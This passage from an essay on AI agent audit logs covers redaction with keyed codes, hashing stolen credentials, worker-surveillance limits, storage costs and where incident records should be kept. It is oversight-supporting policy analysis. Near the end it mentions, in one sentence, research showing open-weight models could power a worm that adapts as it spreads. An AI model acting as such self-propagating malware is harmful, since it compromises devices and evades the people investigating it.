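SAFE's evidence list begins with prompts, but Awesome Copilot's *Agent safety*, a guide for developers, lists logging prompts in audit trails as a common mistake. Both pieces of advice are sensible, because the prompt is often the best evidence of why an agent acted, and it also contains most of the sensitive material.

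The furniture maker's log would contain personal data, including its suppliers' emails, the clerk's name and perhaps a customer's complaint about a late wardrobe. The usual remedy is redaction, which software such as NVIDIA's NeMo Anonymizer can help with. But a program that strips out every bank account number would also remove the thief's. Investigators need to know that two records contain the same number more than they need the number itself, so the software can replace each number with the same code wherever it appears.

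An ordinary hash would not hide an account number for long, so a trusted third party could compute the codes with a secret key that only it holds. The bank and the furniture maker would then get the same code for the same account, and an outsider could not work back to the number. The original would stay with its owner in case a court or investigator needed it.

**Stolen credentials.** The list also includes credentials, and a log of a break-in may contain many working passwords, which is partly why Hugging Face analysed its log on its own machines. A shared body that collected these logs from 100 companies would be a very attractive target for attackers. Companies should therefore cancel the credentials first and send only their hashes. A long random access key is almost impossible to guess from its hash, though a short password would need the keyed method. OpenAI and Hugging Face could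 have compared hashes to discover that they were looking at the same stolen keys, without either company revealing a key.

**Trade secrets.** Competitors can learn how a product works from its system prompts, tool definitions and reasoning traces, and records from a test may describe a model that the developer has not announced. The most practical remedy is access on request, as in the review by METR and Redwood Research. That arrangement protected OpenAI's secrets well, but it let OpenAI choose the period under review. GovAI proposes requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents. For such a law to be of much use, it would have to let the investigator set the scope and let the company object only to publication.

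**Surveillance of workers.** Agents increasingly run on employees' computers, so a log of an agent's activity also records some of what the employee does. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* says that Uber uses a system that reconstructs agents' activity, from the prompt to the outcome, in more than 200,000 sessions a day on 30,000 devices. Uber's purpose is to detect attacks, but similar records could show a manager which employees ask an agent for help with basic tasks, or what time each employee starts work.

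Restricting access protects employees better than redaction, which does little because a manager can often guess whose session it was. A company can let the security team read the contents only after an alert, require a second person to approve each search, log the searches and forbid using the records to assess performance. Employees would have to trust the company to follow these rules, so an outside auditor or a works council should be able to check that it does.

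### What storage costs

The other common objection is expense. Suppose a large company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day with 200 calls in each, and each call leaves 8 kilobytes of text, about four pages. The volume is then:

- 100,000 × 200 = 20 million calls a day
- 20 million × 8 KB = 160 GB a day
- 160 GB × 180 days = 28.8 TB

If the company leaves out the contents and keeps only times, tool names, identifiers and results such as "success", each call might take 0.5 KB. The total over 180 days, roughly the EU's minimum retention period for high-risk systems, falls to 1.8 TB.

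Neither volume is large for a company of this size. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, the full records would cost $576 a month to store and the short ones $36. Making the records searchable costs much more than storing them, and so does securing them and answering requests. Uber's system covers twice as many sessions a day as this example, so a company can evidently process records on this scale.

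The calculation assumes that the company stores each piece of text once. A harness normally resends the whole conversation to the model with every request. If each of the 200 calls adds 8 KB and the company saves every request in full, a session takes 8 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 160,800 KB, or about 161 MB, instead of 1.6 MB. The company would need about 2,900 TB for 180 days, a hundred times as much. It can avoid this by storing each message once and having later records refer to it.

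Companies can also reduce both cost and privacy risk by keeping the contents for a short time and the rest of each record for longer. If the company in the example deletes the contents after 30 days, it needs 4.8 TB for the full records and 1.5 TB for the remaining 150 days of short ones, or 6.3 TB in all. But 30 days would have been too short for the false invoice. The company could therefore keep full records for all 180 days when a session includes a payment to a new account. If one session in a hundred includes such a payment, this adds about 0.24 TB.

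For everything else, a company needs a way to stop the deletion once someone suspects an incident. The furniture maker could send its model provider the session's request number and ask for a hold. The provider would preserve the record without showing it to anyone, and the two companies could argue about access later. American police can already require an online service to preserve a customer's records for 90 days while they seek a court order. A private version would need limits on who can request a hold and how much it can cover, or a company's rivals could make it keep everything.

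### Three places to keep the records

Companies could keep their own records and open them on request, send them to a shared body such as SAFE, or send them to a regulator.

| | Records stay with firms | Shared body | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Fewest copies, but the owner can read or delete them | A second copy and an attractive target; much depends on redaction | A second copy, and the state can read text written by workers and customers |
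| Cost | 28.8 TB for each firm in the example, plus staff to answer requests | 28,800 TB for 1,000 such firms if it takes everything; far less if it takes only incidents | Similar storage, plus public analysts and secure systems |
| Usefulness | Good for a deep inquiry once investigators know whom to ask | Good for matching records and finding patterns among members | Good for dealing with an unwilling firm; firms may tell it less than they must |

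Sending full logs outside the company by default makes little sense, because nearly all of the 20 million calls a day in the example would be uneventful and a shared body would still have to protect them. There is a strong case for leaving most of the records with companies, provided that a hold prevents deletion and an outsider can eventually get access.

But if companies keep everything to themselves, nobody can discover that two of them are investigating the same event. To make that connection, a shared body needs short reports and coded versions of details such as hostnames, account names and credentials. Suppose OpenAI had submitted the code for its Artifactory hostname after the takeover on 5 July, and Hugging Face had submitted the same code when it found the hostname in its own evidence. The body could have put the two companies in touch without seeing either log. It would also have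 had to persuade OpenAI that a problem inside its own network was worth submitting.

A regulator is most useful when a company does not want to cooperate. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. SAFE could only have asked for more information, since its strongest penalty is expulsion and OpenAI has not joined. To investigate, officials need the power to demand logs and staff who can read them, but they don't need a standing copy.

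A mixed arrangement would therefore leave full records with companies, give a shared body brief reports and codes for matching, and let a regulator or an independent investigator obtain the rest after a serious incident. It would still miss people who run open-weight models on their own machines and have no reason to take part. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that such models could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. Investigators of such an attack would have only the victims' records.

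Regulators also have trouble getting information from companies abroad. Australia, for example, had to wait for an email from an American company. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reports that in October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that countries test a voluntary system for exchanging reports of AI failures and near misses. It would start with shared incident categories and a secure way to report incidents. Finland and Norway said that talks between experts would follow, but nobody has set a timetable.
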